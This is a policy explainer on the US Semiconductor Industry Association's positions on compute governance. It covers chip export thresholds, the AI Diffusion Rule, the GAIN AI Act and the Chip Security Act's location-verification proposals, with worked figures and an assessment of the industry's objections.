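# The Semiconductor Industry Association and proposals to govern frontier AI through chips

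## What the association is, and why chips are proposed as a means of governing AI

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is the main trade body of the US chip industry. It works in Washington on taxes, tariffs, research money, visas, and the export rules that determine which chips American companies may sell abroad and to whom. Those export rules are also the leading working example of compute governance, which means steering or overseeing AI development by controlling, or gathering information about, the chips and data centres it needs. Some researchers and legislators want to extend this approach. SIA's members design and make these chips, along with many others that the same rules can cover. SIA regularly responds to requests for comment on export rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces them.

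### Members and methods

SIA told BIS in its March 2025 comments that it represents more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US firms. It calls its membership a "coalition of competitors". Its recruiting page, *Join SIA*, lists four classes of membership. Charter members are chip designers and manufacturers headquartered in the United States. Foreign designers and manufacturers can join if they have a significant US presence. Suppliers to the industry have their own class, and companies that neither design nor make chips can join as partners.

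SIA's members sell very different products. Its 2024 board included John Neuffer, the association's president and chief executive, and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Nvidia dominates the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do the bulk arithmetic of training and running AI models. The board also included executives of Texas Instruments and Microchip (analogue chips and microcontrollers), Skyworks and Qorvo (radio parts for phones), Micron (memory) and onsemi (power chips for cars and factories). Few SIA members sell accelerators, so a rule that names only accelerators does not cover most of the other members' products, while a broader rule can reach chips that nobody would use to train a large model.

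In January 2025, BIS issued a rule telling chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip from the 16/14-nanometre generation of manufacturing, or a later one, was a controlled AI chip for data centres, unless an approved party attested otherwise. BIS had concluded that some customers might order a chip just under the limits and have another company package it into something more powerful. The 16/14-nanometre generation is about a decade old and includes phone processors as well as accelerators. In its March 2025 comments, SIA asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it thought unlikely to be used for AI training. (An Nvidia H100, a data-centre accelerator launched in 2022, has 80 billion.) It also asked for relief for prototypes, including the shared wafers on which several customers split the cost of a few hundred trial chips each.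 And it asked BIS not to count the "dummy" transistors that manufacturers add to keep a chip's surface even, since these compute nothing.

Licensing can intensify rivalries among accelerator makers. In its January 2024 comments to BIS, SIA asked the bureau to fast-track competitors' comparable products whenever it licensed one company's product, ideally with the same effective date. SIA complained that companies relied on rumour and market research to learn what BIS would license.

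Still, the makers of ordinary chips have a stake in AI data centres. In *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, SIA's director of market research wrote that a single AI server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips, including memory, analogue and other basic parts (LaRocca, 2026). When one member loses a sale of accelerators, other members can therefore lose sales too.

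SIA acts mostly through regulatory filings, public statements and joint letters. Its filings to BIS are long and go through a rule clause by clause, while its public statements are short. On 7 October 2022, the day the Commerce Department announced the first broad controls on advanced chips for China, SIA issued the two-sentence *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022). In May 2026, SIA and 17 other business groups signed a letter urging Congress to extend a tax credit for chip production.

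SIA also lobbies directly, and reported spending $450,000 on this from January to March 2026, compared with $500,000 in the disclosure it filed in April 2025. Chip controls account for only part of the 2026 sum, which covers nine subject areas, from immigration to chemical regulation. SIA listed the same three lobbyists for all nine. Its lobbying report for April to June 2026 lists about a dozen bills on export controls and chip smuggling, several more than the quarter before. US law requires lobbying groups to name the bills they worked on but not which side they took, so the list doesn't show whether SIA backed or opposed a bill.

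### The case for governing AI through chips

The case for governing AI through chips usually starts with *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues. AI development draws on data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are hard to govern because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost, but computing power comes from physical objects. Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why this makes computing power a good place to intervene.

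Large-scale computing is detectable, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that need conspicuous amounts of power and cooling. It is excludable, because a government can stop a shipment of chips but not the spread of a published method. It is also quantifiable, because regulators can count chips, look up how fast each one works and estimate how much computation a training run used. Few firms supply it, so a rule that binds a handful of companies can reach nearly every frontier developer in the world. Nvidia designs most of the leading accelerators, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

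Governments could use this position to learn who is building what, to shift resources towards some developers or uses and away from others, and to enforce rules by cutting off those who break them, according to Sastry and colleagues. They also warned that careless compute governance could invade privacy, cause economic harm and concentrate power, and they wanted it to exclude small-scale computing and non-AI chips. They expected it to become less effective as better algorithms and hardware let developers reach a given capability with less computing power.

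Much of the earlier thinking used training computation as a proxy for what a model can do. Developers have since found that a model also performs better if it computes for longer when answering, which is called inference scaling. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that if capability comes increasingly from inference scaling, rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation will miss part of what makes a model capable, and developers will have less need to gather all their chips in one large site. This weakens the claim that frontier AI is easy to detect and measure. The case for counting chips is less affected, because computing for longer when answering also requires chips.

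Three levers recur in the proposals:

- Export thresholds require a licence for, or forbid, the sale abroad of chips above a certain performance or beyond a certain total quantity, as in the country caps of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.
- Know-your-customer checks oblige a seller to establish who its customer is, who owns the customer and what the purchase is for, and some proposals extend the duty to cloud companies that rent chips out.
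- Location verification means any method of confirming that an exported chip is where its owner says it is, the subject of the Chip Security Act, one of the bills on SIA's lobbying list.

People support these levers for two reasons. One is to keep advanced chips from China, so that the United States and its allies stay ahead in military and commercial AI. The other is to oversee dangerous AI wherever someone builds it. A rule that serves the first goal may do nothing for the second. Export thresholds, for example, may restrict a Chinese weather service that wants accelerators for forecasting, but they don't apply to a company that trains a hazardous model in Texas. Customer checks and location verification could serve either goal, depending on how the government uses the information.

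In January 2024, SIA's comments described the export controls as mainly an effort to deter China from progressing towards leading-edge manufacturing. In March 2025, SIA took AI training to be the main national security concern behind the controls on the chips themselves.

### How the rules measure a chip

An export threshold needs a yardstick, and the US rules use total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values the chip works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

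TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The rule BIS issued in October 2023 set the main control threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Multiplying by bit length makes performance at different precisions comparable. The H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both.

If the rule limited only TPP, a buyer refused one large chip could order several small ones, each under the threshold, and wire them together. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of a little over 19, well above the control threshold of 5.92. Density matters most for smaller chips. For example, a hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area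 of 500 square millimetres would fall below the TPP threshold, but its density would be 8, so its maker would need a licence to sell it to China under the 2023 rule.

SIA objected to that outcome in January 2024. BIS had created a lighter procedure, under which an exporter notifies the bureau and waits for its response instead of applying for a full licence, but had closed it to dense data-centre chips even when their TPP was below 4,800. SIA saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" for the exclusion, since BIS itself had treated chips under 4,800 as less powerful. The thresholds may change, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in November, in *USTR Greer signals no softening on export controls for chips*, that Washington was working on a revised export framework.

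### SIA's argument from revenue

SIA accepts that the government may control chips, and in the March 2025 comments it called export controls "necessary tools for safeguarding national security". It objects to how broad the controls are and how the United States makes them. It bases these objections on an argument about money that has changed little from one filing to the next.

The argument starts from the fact that US chip companies make most of their sales overseas. SIA told BIS in January 2024 that overseas markets made up more than 80% of US chip sales. In March 2025 it said they made up roughly 70% of revenue, and Opportimes (2026) reported a later SIA submission that put the share for 2025 at just over 70%. China is the largest single market, accounting for 31% of the world's chip purchases in 2022 and 35% of US companies' sales, according to SIA's 2024 filing.

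US chip companies spend roughly 20% of their revenue on research and development, among the highest rates of any sector, SIA wrote in March 2025. Its annual reports give slightly lower figures. Converge Digest, in *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments*, cites a rate of 17.7% for 2024 from one of them, and LaRocca's numbers for 2025, $76.8 billion of research on $425 billion of sales, work out to about 18%. Sales pay for research, research keeps US products ahead, and better products bring in more sales. SIA calls this loop the "virtuous innovation cycle", a term it borrows from the Boston Consulting Group.

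Export controls shrink the market, which reduces the revenue available for research. If companies kept spending 20% of revenue on research, every billion dollars of lost revenue would reduce research spending by $200 million. SIA could cite a December 2023 Commerce Department assessment, which acknowledged that export controls may reduce the funds available for corporate research.

SIA argues that export controls also reduce sales of chips they do not cover. US jurisdiction can extend to goods made abroad with American technology, so a foreign manufacturer that builds a US component into its product may need Washington's permission to sell that product. Because the rules are complicated and change, some customers who are not subject to them still replace US components with others to be safe. This is called design-out, and it helps explain why SIA, most of whose members sell uncontrolled chips,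 cares so much about rules for accelerators.

SIA also argues that controls drawn too widely would help finance the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. When controls cover only the most advanced chips, a Chinese rival has little commercial reason to develop its own, because the investment is huge, the protected market is small and the technology keeps advancing. Controls on less advanced products shut American sellers out of a much bigger Chinese market, and the rival can use its revenue from that market to develop more advanced chips.

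On this basis, SIA makes three demands. The first is that controls be narrow, as it had already urged in a brief statement in October 2022. Besides the exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, it has asked for a mass-market exclusion for chips that shops sell from stock to anyone and that buyers install themselves. SIA argues that no government can effectively control goods sold that way.

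SIA also wants allies to adopt the same controls, because otherwise foreign competitors will take the orders that US companies have to refuse. In 2024 it complained that even governments with similar lists of controlled goods had not copied the American restrictions on particular users and uses. It wants trade agreements that open other markets to US chips.

SIA also wants the government to make the rules with the industry. BIS has issued its main chip rules as interim final rules, which take legal force without public comment on a draft first. SIA would rather see proposals first. In January 2024 it welcomed the Commerce Department's plan to revive an advisory committee of exporters, and fourteen months later it complained that the committee had never materialised. By then it also wanted the department to review its past chip controls, establish whether they had achieved their security aims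 and how far foreign customers had designed US technology out of their products, and consider whether other policies might work better.

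## Export thresholds and country caps: do they cost more than they protect?

SIA wants narrow export controls, and in October 2023 BIS asked the industry how to narrow them. The bureau wanted thresholds that would cover only the chips of concern for training large AI systems, and a more precise definition of chips that companies do not design or market for data centres.

SIA replied in January 2024 without proposing a number. It suggested that companies and officials discuss finer technical limits in forums such as the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, through which industry advises BIS. It also asked for the mass-market exclusion and for easier terms for data-centre chips under 4,800 TPP. SIA proposed defining a data centre, roughly, as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data. It hoped this would distinguish the sites where developers train models from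 the scattered machines that only run them.

The mass-market exclusion sorts chips by how shops sell them, which is a poor guide to what buyers can do with them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the 2023 rule covered it even though shops sold it from stock. SIA is probably right that no government can track single cards bought over the counter, but orders for thousands are easier to notice, and the exclusion as SIA worded it has no quantity limit.

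### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited the total quantity of AI chips that could be exported to almost every country. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier held 18 destinations that BIS considered low-risk, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The bottom tier held China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, and the existing restrictions on them stayed in place. All other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, were in the middle tier.

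Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP. BIS would add up the shipments it licensed, and once they reached the cap it would presume against further licences. A separate exception let a buyer in either of the upper tiers import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100, these limits come to:

Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Exception per buyer: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s a year

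In the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, the White House said it expected the great majority of orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions, to fit within the exception and so not count towards the cap. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for "validated" status and build well beyond the cap. On this account, the cap was mainly a way to make large buyers accept security conditions in return for chips.

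The rule's defenders could also point out that banning sales to China does little if Chinese developers can smuggle the same chips through a third country or rent them there. This gap in the older controls was still open in December 2026. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all of which were in the rule's middle tier. But these reports don't show that a cap would have solved the problem. A country could host a large cluster for a Chinese customer and remain far below 50,000 H100s, so preventing this would have depended mostly on the security conditions and customer checks.

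### Which of SIA's objections a redraft could meet

SIA submitted its comments to BIS in April 2025, a month before the deadline, because companies would have had to comply with the rule from the day the comment period closed. Several of its objections concern faults that BIS could have fixed while keeping a cap.

The caps gave India and Luxembourg the same allotment, so Luxembourg was allowed roughly 2,000 times as much computing power per inhabitant. BIS could have scaled the caps to population or economic output. SIA also objected that the middle tier included more than twenty NATO allies, among them Poland and Czechia. The correct number is 19, but the objection still holds. SIA wanted BIS to use the country groups already in its regulations. The caps also made no allowance for chips that were in a country temporarily or that replaced failed ones. The licence exception excluded sales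 through distributors, even when the manufacturer knew who the final customer was.

The rule's oddest fault came from its interaction with the foundry due diligence rule, which BIS published the same week. That rule presumes that most modern logic chips are data-centre chips. A chip often crosses several borders before anyone can use it, since one country may make the wafer, another package the chip and a third assemble the server. In a hypothetical case from SIA, chips with 0.9 million TPP of real capacity added 2.7 million TPP to the running totals of the countries they passed through. A country with a large packaging industry, such as Malaysia, could have used up its cap without gaining a data centre. In some cases the factory would not have known what to count, because it could not rely on the specifications of a designer that BIS had not approved. Counting chips only where someone installs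 them would remove most of this problem.

SIA's complaint about cloud companies is harder to judge. It warned that a single large provider could use up a country's cap and leave nothing for its rivals, and that companies would apply early and for more than they needed to shut others out. Both are real risks with a first-come, first-served quota, and BIS could have reduced them by limiting each company's share. The largest US providers could also have sought validated status instead of competing for the quota. SIA also objected to that option, saying it would concentrate the market among a few companies.

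Other objections would apply to any redraft. SIA argued that caps push foreign customers towards suppliers outside the United States, even when the alternatives are worse, and asked that any future policy avoid creating such incentives. Any cap low enough to limit sales gives some buyers a reason to look elsewhere, so a government that applied this principle strictly could not have a cap. SIA proposed no other figure for the cap. It questioned whether BIS had enough staff to run the system, which is a fair point about this rule but could also be an argument for a larger bureau.

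### Fixed thresholds and better algorithms

SIA also said that the thresholds would soon be out of date. Some of its members had seen the TPP of their products grow nearly fourfold in two years and expected it to keep doubling or tripling. If chips reached four times the H100's TPP, the yearly exception would cover about 425 of them instead of 1,700. The buyer would still get the same computing power, because the limit is on total TPP. But SIA argued that ordinary data centres are growing too, so a fixed limit would affect more and more customers who have no plans to build a frontier model. This implies that BIS should keep raising the limit.

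Algorithmic progress can let advanced models fall below a compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same number as its threshold for controlling exports of unpublished models, so it would not have covered them.

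At 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s would need roughly two months to perform 10^26 operations, while 1,700 would need nearly five years. BIS could reasonably regard the smaller quantity as harmless. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, after one year the 1,700 chips could train an equally capable model in a little over nine months, and after two years in under two months. BIS would have to lower the exception every year to keep a given capability out of reach, while SIA's members were asking BIS to raise it.

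This is a serious problem for thresholds meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. It matters less if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, because better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### What the controls have cost

SIA argues that controls will reduce sales and therefore research. Nvidia is the clearest test, since the controls apply to its main products. According to its annual reports, its revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023, just after the first broad controls, to $130 billion two years later. Revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion to $17.1 billion over the same period, partly because Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply with the rules. China's share of the total fell from 21% to 13%.

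The losses grew when Washington began restricting weaker chips too. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments and told investors it would lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling the more powerful H200 in China under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue there, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter.

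These sums are large, but Nvidia's spending on research and development still rose, from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. Revenue grew much faster, so research fell from 27% of revenue to 10%. SIA's assumption that research spending moves in step with sales therefore fits Nvidia badly, though it may fit a low-margin maker of analogue chips much better.

The boom could also be hiding the cost of the controls. While Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, it can sell the ones it withholds from China to someone else, so the controls change who buys the chips more than how much Nvidia earns. Once supply catches up with demand, Nvidia would have no replacement buyer and would lose the revenue. SIA's argument would then be stronger than it appears from the sales figures since 2022.

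There is less evidence on design-out. In January 2024 SIA suggested that the experience of other industries under export controls, such as satellites and machine tools, might hold lessons. It also cited a count of Chinese chip factories' tenders for machinery from January to August 2023, in which local manufacturers won about 47%. The count shows that Chinese toolmakers were gaining ground, but not how much of the gain came from US controls rather than from the subsidies for self-sufficiency that Beijing had been paying since long before 2022. It also covers machines inside China, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would mostly have affected chip buyers elsewhere. On those buyers, SIA noted in its 2025 comments that Alibaba and Huawei were expanding their cloud businesses in emerging markets, but it did not estimate how many sales American companies had lost. SIA asked the Commerce Department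 to measure design-out, which suggests that it had no good measure of its own.

Foreign customers can switch suppliers only if another supplier has chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese companies. At that level of output, a middle-tier country that reached its cap could not easily have turned to Huawei. But Kessler's estimate covered only one year, and caps that last for years give a rival time to expand.

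### Why the Commerce Department dropped the rule

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also cites harm to innovation and to US chipmakers' competitive position as the reasons for the rescission.

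Four weeks earlier, SIA had also argued that the rule would hold back innovation and burden companies. It had objected to the middle-tier status of NATO allies, but had not argued that the rule would damage diplomatic relations. Some of the shared language came from the administration. SIA's comments open by quoting a January 2025 White House fact sheet on how "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" stifle innovation, and they cite President Trump's executive order on AI from the same month. SIA was arguing that the previous administration's rule violated the new administration's own principles. Nvidia also opposed the rule publicly, and middle-tier governments had their own reasons to complain.

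The timing is consistent with SIA having had some influence, but it doesn't establish how much. Cases where the industry and the administration disagreed are more informative. For example, the administration restricted the H20 chip that same spring, which cost one of SIA's most important members billions of dollars.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the December 2026 defence bill

A few months later the dispute moved to Congress. The GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips. Its supporters attached it to the annual defence bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy advocacy group, urged senators to keep it in the bill, calling it a pragmatic way to put American buyers ahead of rivals such as China.

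John Neuffer (2025), SIA's president at the time, asked congressional leaders to remove the measure. It would have required a company to certify that no American buyer wanted the chips, or the government would presume that the export licence should be denied. Neuffer argued that nobody could honestly certify this. Any American company could block an export indefinitely by signalling interest, and the normal months of production time for chips made to order might count as a backlog. Applicants would also have had to publish information about their prices and customers. By SIA's reading, the measure extended restrictions to more than 140 additional countries and to chips for games consoles, well beyond the rivals its supporters had in mind.

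Some of these objections are again about drafting, and a narrower bill could have left out the consoles and the published prices. The main disagreement was over whether American buyers faced a shortage. If they did, exports to China left fewer chips for them, and a right of first refusal would have helped. Neuffer wrote that the bill was not needed to ensure an adequate supply. That fits SIA's revenue argument, because lost exports only cost the industry money if it has chips to spare.

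The Senate's version of the defence bill, passed in October 2025, included the GAIN AI Act. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* noted that the House version did not. By then David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Congress left it out of the final law. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Because the White House and Nvidia were on the same side as SIA, it is hard to tell from the outcome what SIA could have achieved alone.

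The next defence bill may turn out differently. In July, Chow reported on a move to add three export-control bills to it (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Scott signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to Politico (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress had not yet passed the package.

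The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it has a provision on remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by foreign toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. The Chip Security Act concerns tracking chips after export.

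The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes that bill, but SIA's earlier filings don't make clear where it stands on the other two. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales that SIA says pay for research, but it targets the most advanced chips, where SIA has long said controls belong. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions, which SIA has wanted for years. But SIA also warned in 2024 that when American companies can't service machines already in Chinese factories, the factories replace them with Chinese ones. Negotiators have since replaced the MATCH Act's outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that it get American permission.

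## Tracking chips after export: is it feasible, and would it drive buyers away?

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that congressional leaders want to add to the defence bill, would make exporters verify where their advanced AI chips are after the chips leave the United States. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025 in response to reports of smuggling into China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also called on the government to explore location verification for advanced AI chips (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

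### SIA's position since 2024

SIA had raised doubts before the bill was introduced. In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked whether technical features built into a chip could justify exempting it from export controls. SIA replied in January 2024 with a "cautionary note" about what some people were calling on-chip governance. It warned that foreign customers might avoid American chips with such features because they worried about privacy or surveillance by the US government. SIA also thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could track semiconductors in this way, since the industry ships more than a trillion of them a year.

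The trillion chips include the cheap controllers in washing machines and car doors. The Chip Security Act covers only chips and computers that already fall under the export controls on advanced computing. In a letter about the bill to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 July 2025, SIA and six other trade associations estimated that it would require tracking tens of millions of chips and servers, at least 10,000 times fewer than a trillion.

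The July letter was also more technical. The associations wrote that nobody had tried location tracking at global scale or against people determined to defeat it, and that many data centres have no internet connection or an intermittent one. They warned that smugglers would look for ways round the checks, hurried security features could create new vulnerabilities for hackers to exploit, and foreign customers would trust American technology less. Instead, they wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, to lead a review of whether tracking was feasible. They also asked Congress to give the enforcement agencies more money first, and to legislate technical requirements only as a last resort.

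In March 2026 SIA opposed the bill in its own name, saying it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". "Potentially infeasible" is a weaker claim than the earlier "highly unlikely", but by then SIA was discussing far fewer chips. It also warned that the bill would hinder exports of the "American AI technology stack", which the Trump administration was promoting. SIA offered to explore other approaches with Congress but did not name any, and it did not repeat the request for a NIST review.

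### How a server can tell where a chip is

Satellite positioning works badly for this purpose, because the signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative uses the time a chip takes to answer a message, often called a ping:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
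3. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip answered, and stops the timer.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the message could have covered in that time.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. The message had to go there and back, so:

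Greatest distance = 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km

Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The reply arrived sooner, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. Even if the message had travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 1.5 times the speed assumed here, the chip could be no more than 600 kilometres from Singapore.

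A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server's ping but can't make it arrive faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is close by. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy or the cable may take a roundabout route, so the server would repeat the ping and keep the shortest time. That time limits how far the chip can be from the server, which gives a circle on the map. With several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

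The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed signals travel through fibre, an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size. This is easily accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to detect that the buyer has sold the chip to a barred company across town, which also counts as diversion.

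The method appears to be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose researchers support location verification, estimates that the firmware update could cost less than $1 million, Transformer reports. The method would also need 100 to 500 servers near the world's main data centres, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used ordinary Google cloud servers instead, which suggests that much of the network already exists. These figures leave out the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail the check, which could easily exceed the cost of the servers.

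### How much smuggling there is

Smuggling often begins with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips lawfully, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in this way in three months. Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that nobody can be confident of the true number, so the trade associations had a point when they asked Congress to establish the scale of the problem before legislating. But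 tracking is one of the few ways to do that, because it would show how many exported chips had stopped responding from where they should be.

In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026, he testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). SIA had already opposed diversion in its March 2026 statement and treated it as a risk that needed a response, so Huang's change of mind weakens Nvidia's old position more than SIA's.

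### How the bill changed

The May 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exporters fit every covered chip with a mechanism for verifying its location. The mechanism could be software, so the bill did not necessarily require new hardware. Critics still thought the deadline was unrealistic, since major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. IAPS thought a software version might take as little as six months, partly because Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key.

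The House committee's draft substitute of 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was much more flexible. It extended the deadline to a year and replaced the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a mechanism with one that they be "secured by" one. It then listed what would count:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular certification by an American-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it still controls all its chips
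- pings from a trusted server
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds can establish location with significant confidence.

The draft also let the department limit the rules to products marketed for AI data centres. It exempted contract manufacturers that had not designed the chips they made. Exporters would still have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with, and the department could keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it.

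The trade associations sent their letter six days after the date on the draft, so the letter does not explain these changes, though earlier lobbying may have played a part. The associations thanked the committee for its outreach to industry, so the two sides had evidently been talking, and the exemption for contract manufacturers is the kind of provision chip companies tend to request. Industry probably had some influence, but it is unclear who asked for what.

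The associations complained that the bill assumed every data centre had a reliable connection, although the draft accepted audits. They may not have seen the draft when they wrote. SIA's statement of March 2026 is harder to explain this way. It described the bill as a blanket mandate for on-chip mechanisms, but the July draft let an exporter comply through audits without changing the chip. In November 2026 the bill still offered a choice of inspections, company attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

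### How well the objections hold up

Nobody has tried location verification on every advanced chip in the world. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls the associations' demand for validation at that scale a Catch-22, because only deployment could provide it. The group points to working prototypes on the H100 and to Nvidia's statement that software-based verification is "technically feasible to develop".

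A prototype can't show how many false alarms a large system would produce, though. If network trouble made one chip in a thousand fail the check one day, a fleet of ten million would generate 10,000 alarms, and BIS has few people to investigate them. Starting with the countries where diversion is most common would reveal the error rate at a manageable scale. A NIST review could help set standards for that first stage. But the associations proposed no deadline for the review, and exporters would have had no new duty while it ran.

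Audits largely solve the problem of disconnected data centres, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites them as the option for such sites. But they need inspectors and show only where the chips were on the day of the visit. The associations' request for more enforcement money is therefore sound whether or not Congress passes the bill. Location data would help a small bureau decide which sites to visit.

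Evasion is a more serious difficulty. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a computer near the server and have that computer answer while the chip was in China. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys or find a flaw common to all the chips. The House draft required the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating tracking at scale. That is the right thing to measure, because most of the smuggling would stop if beating the check cost more per chip than smuggling the chip earned.

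An owner could also block the pings. BIS would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but the chip would keep working. This kind of tracking can't recover a lost shipment, and an investigation is no threat to a shell company that has already vanished, but the seller can stop the next shipment if it notices in time. Tracking also doesn't help when a Chinese developer rents chips that stay in Malaysia and uses them over the internet.

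Much of the fear that tracking would create security holes comes from a different proposal, the kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in. A ping only requires the chip to identify itself and reveals nothing about the data it is processing. Any added firmware can contain mistakes, but this function is narrow and Nvidia's chips can already prove their identity.

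CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the draft bill as prohibiting features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process. But the July draft provides only that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or anything that undermines cybersecurity. It does not forbid the department from requiring these under other powers. A foreign buyer who distrusts Washington could reasonably want a firmer promise.

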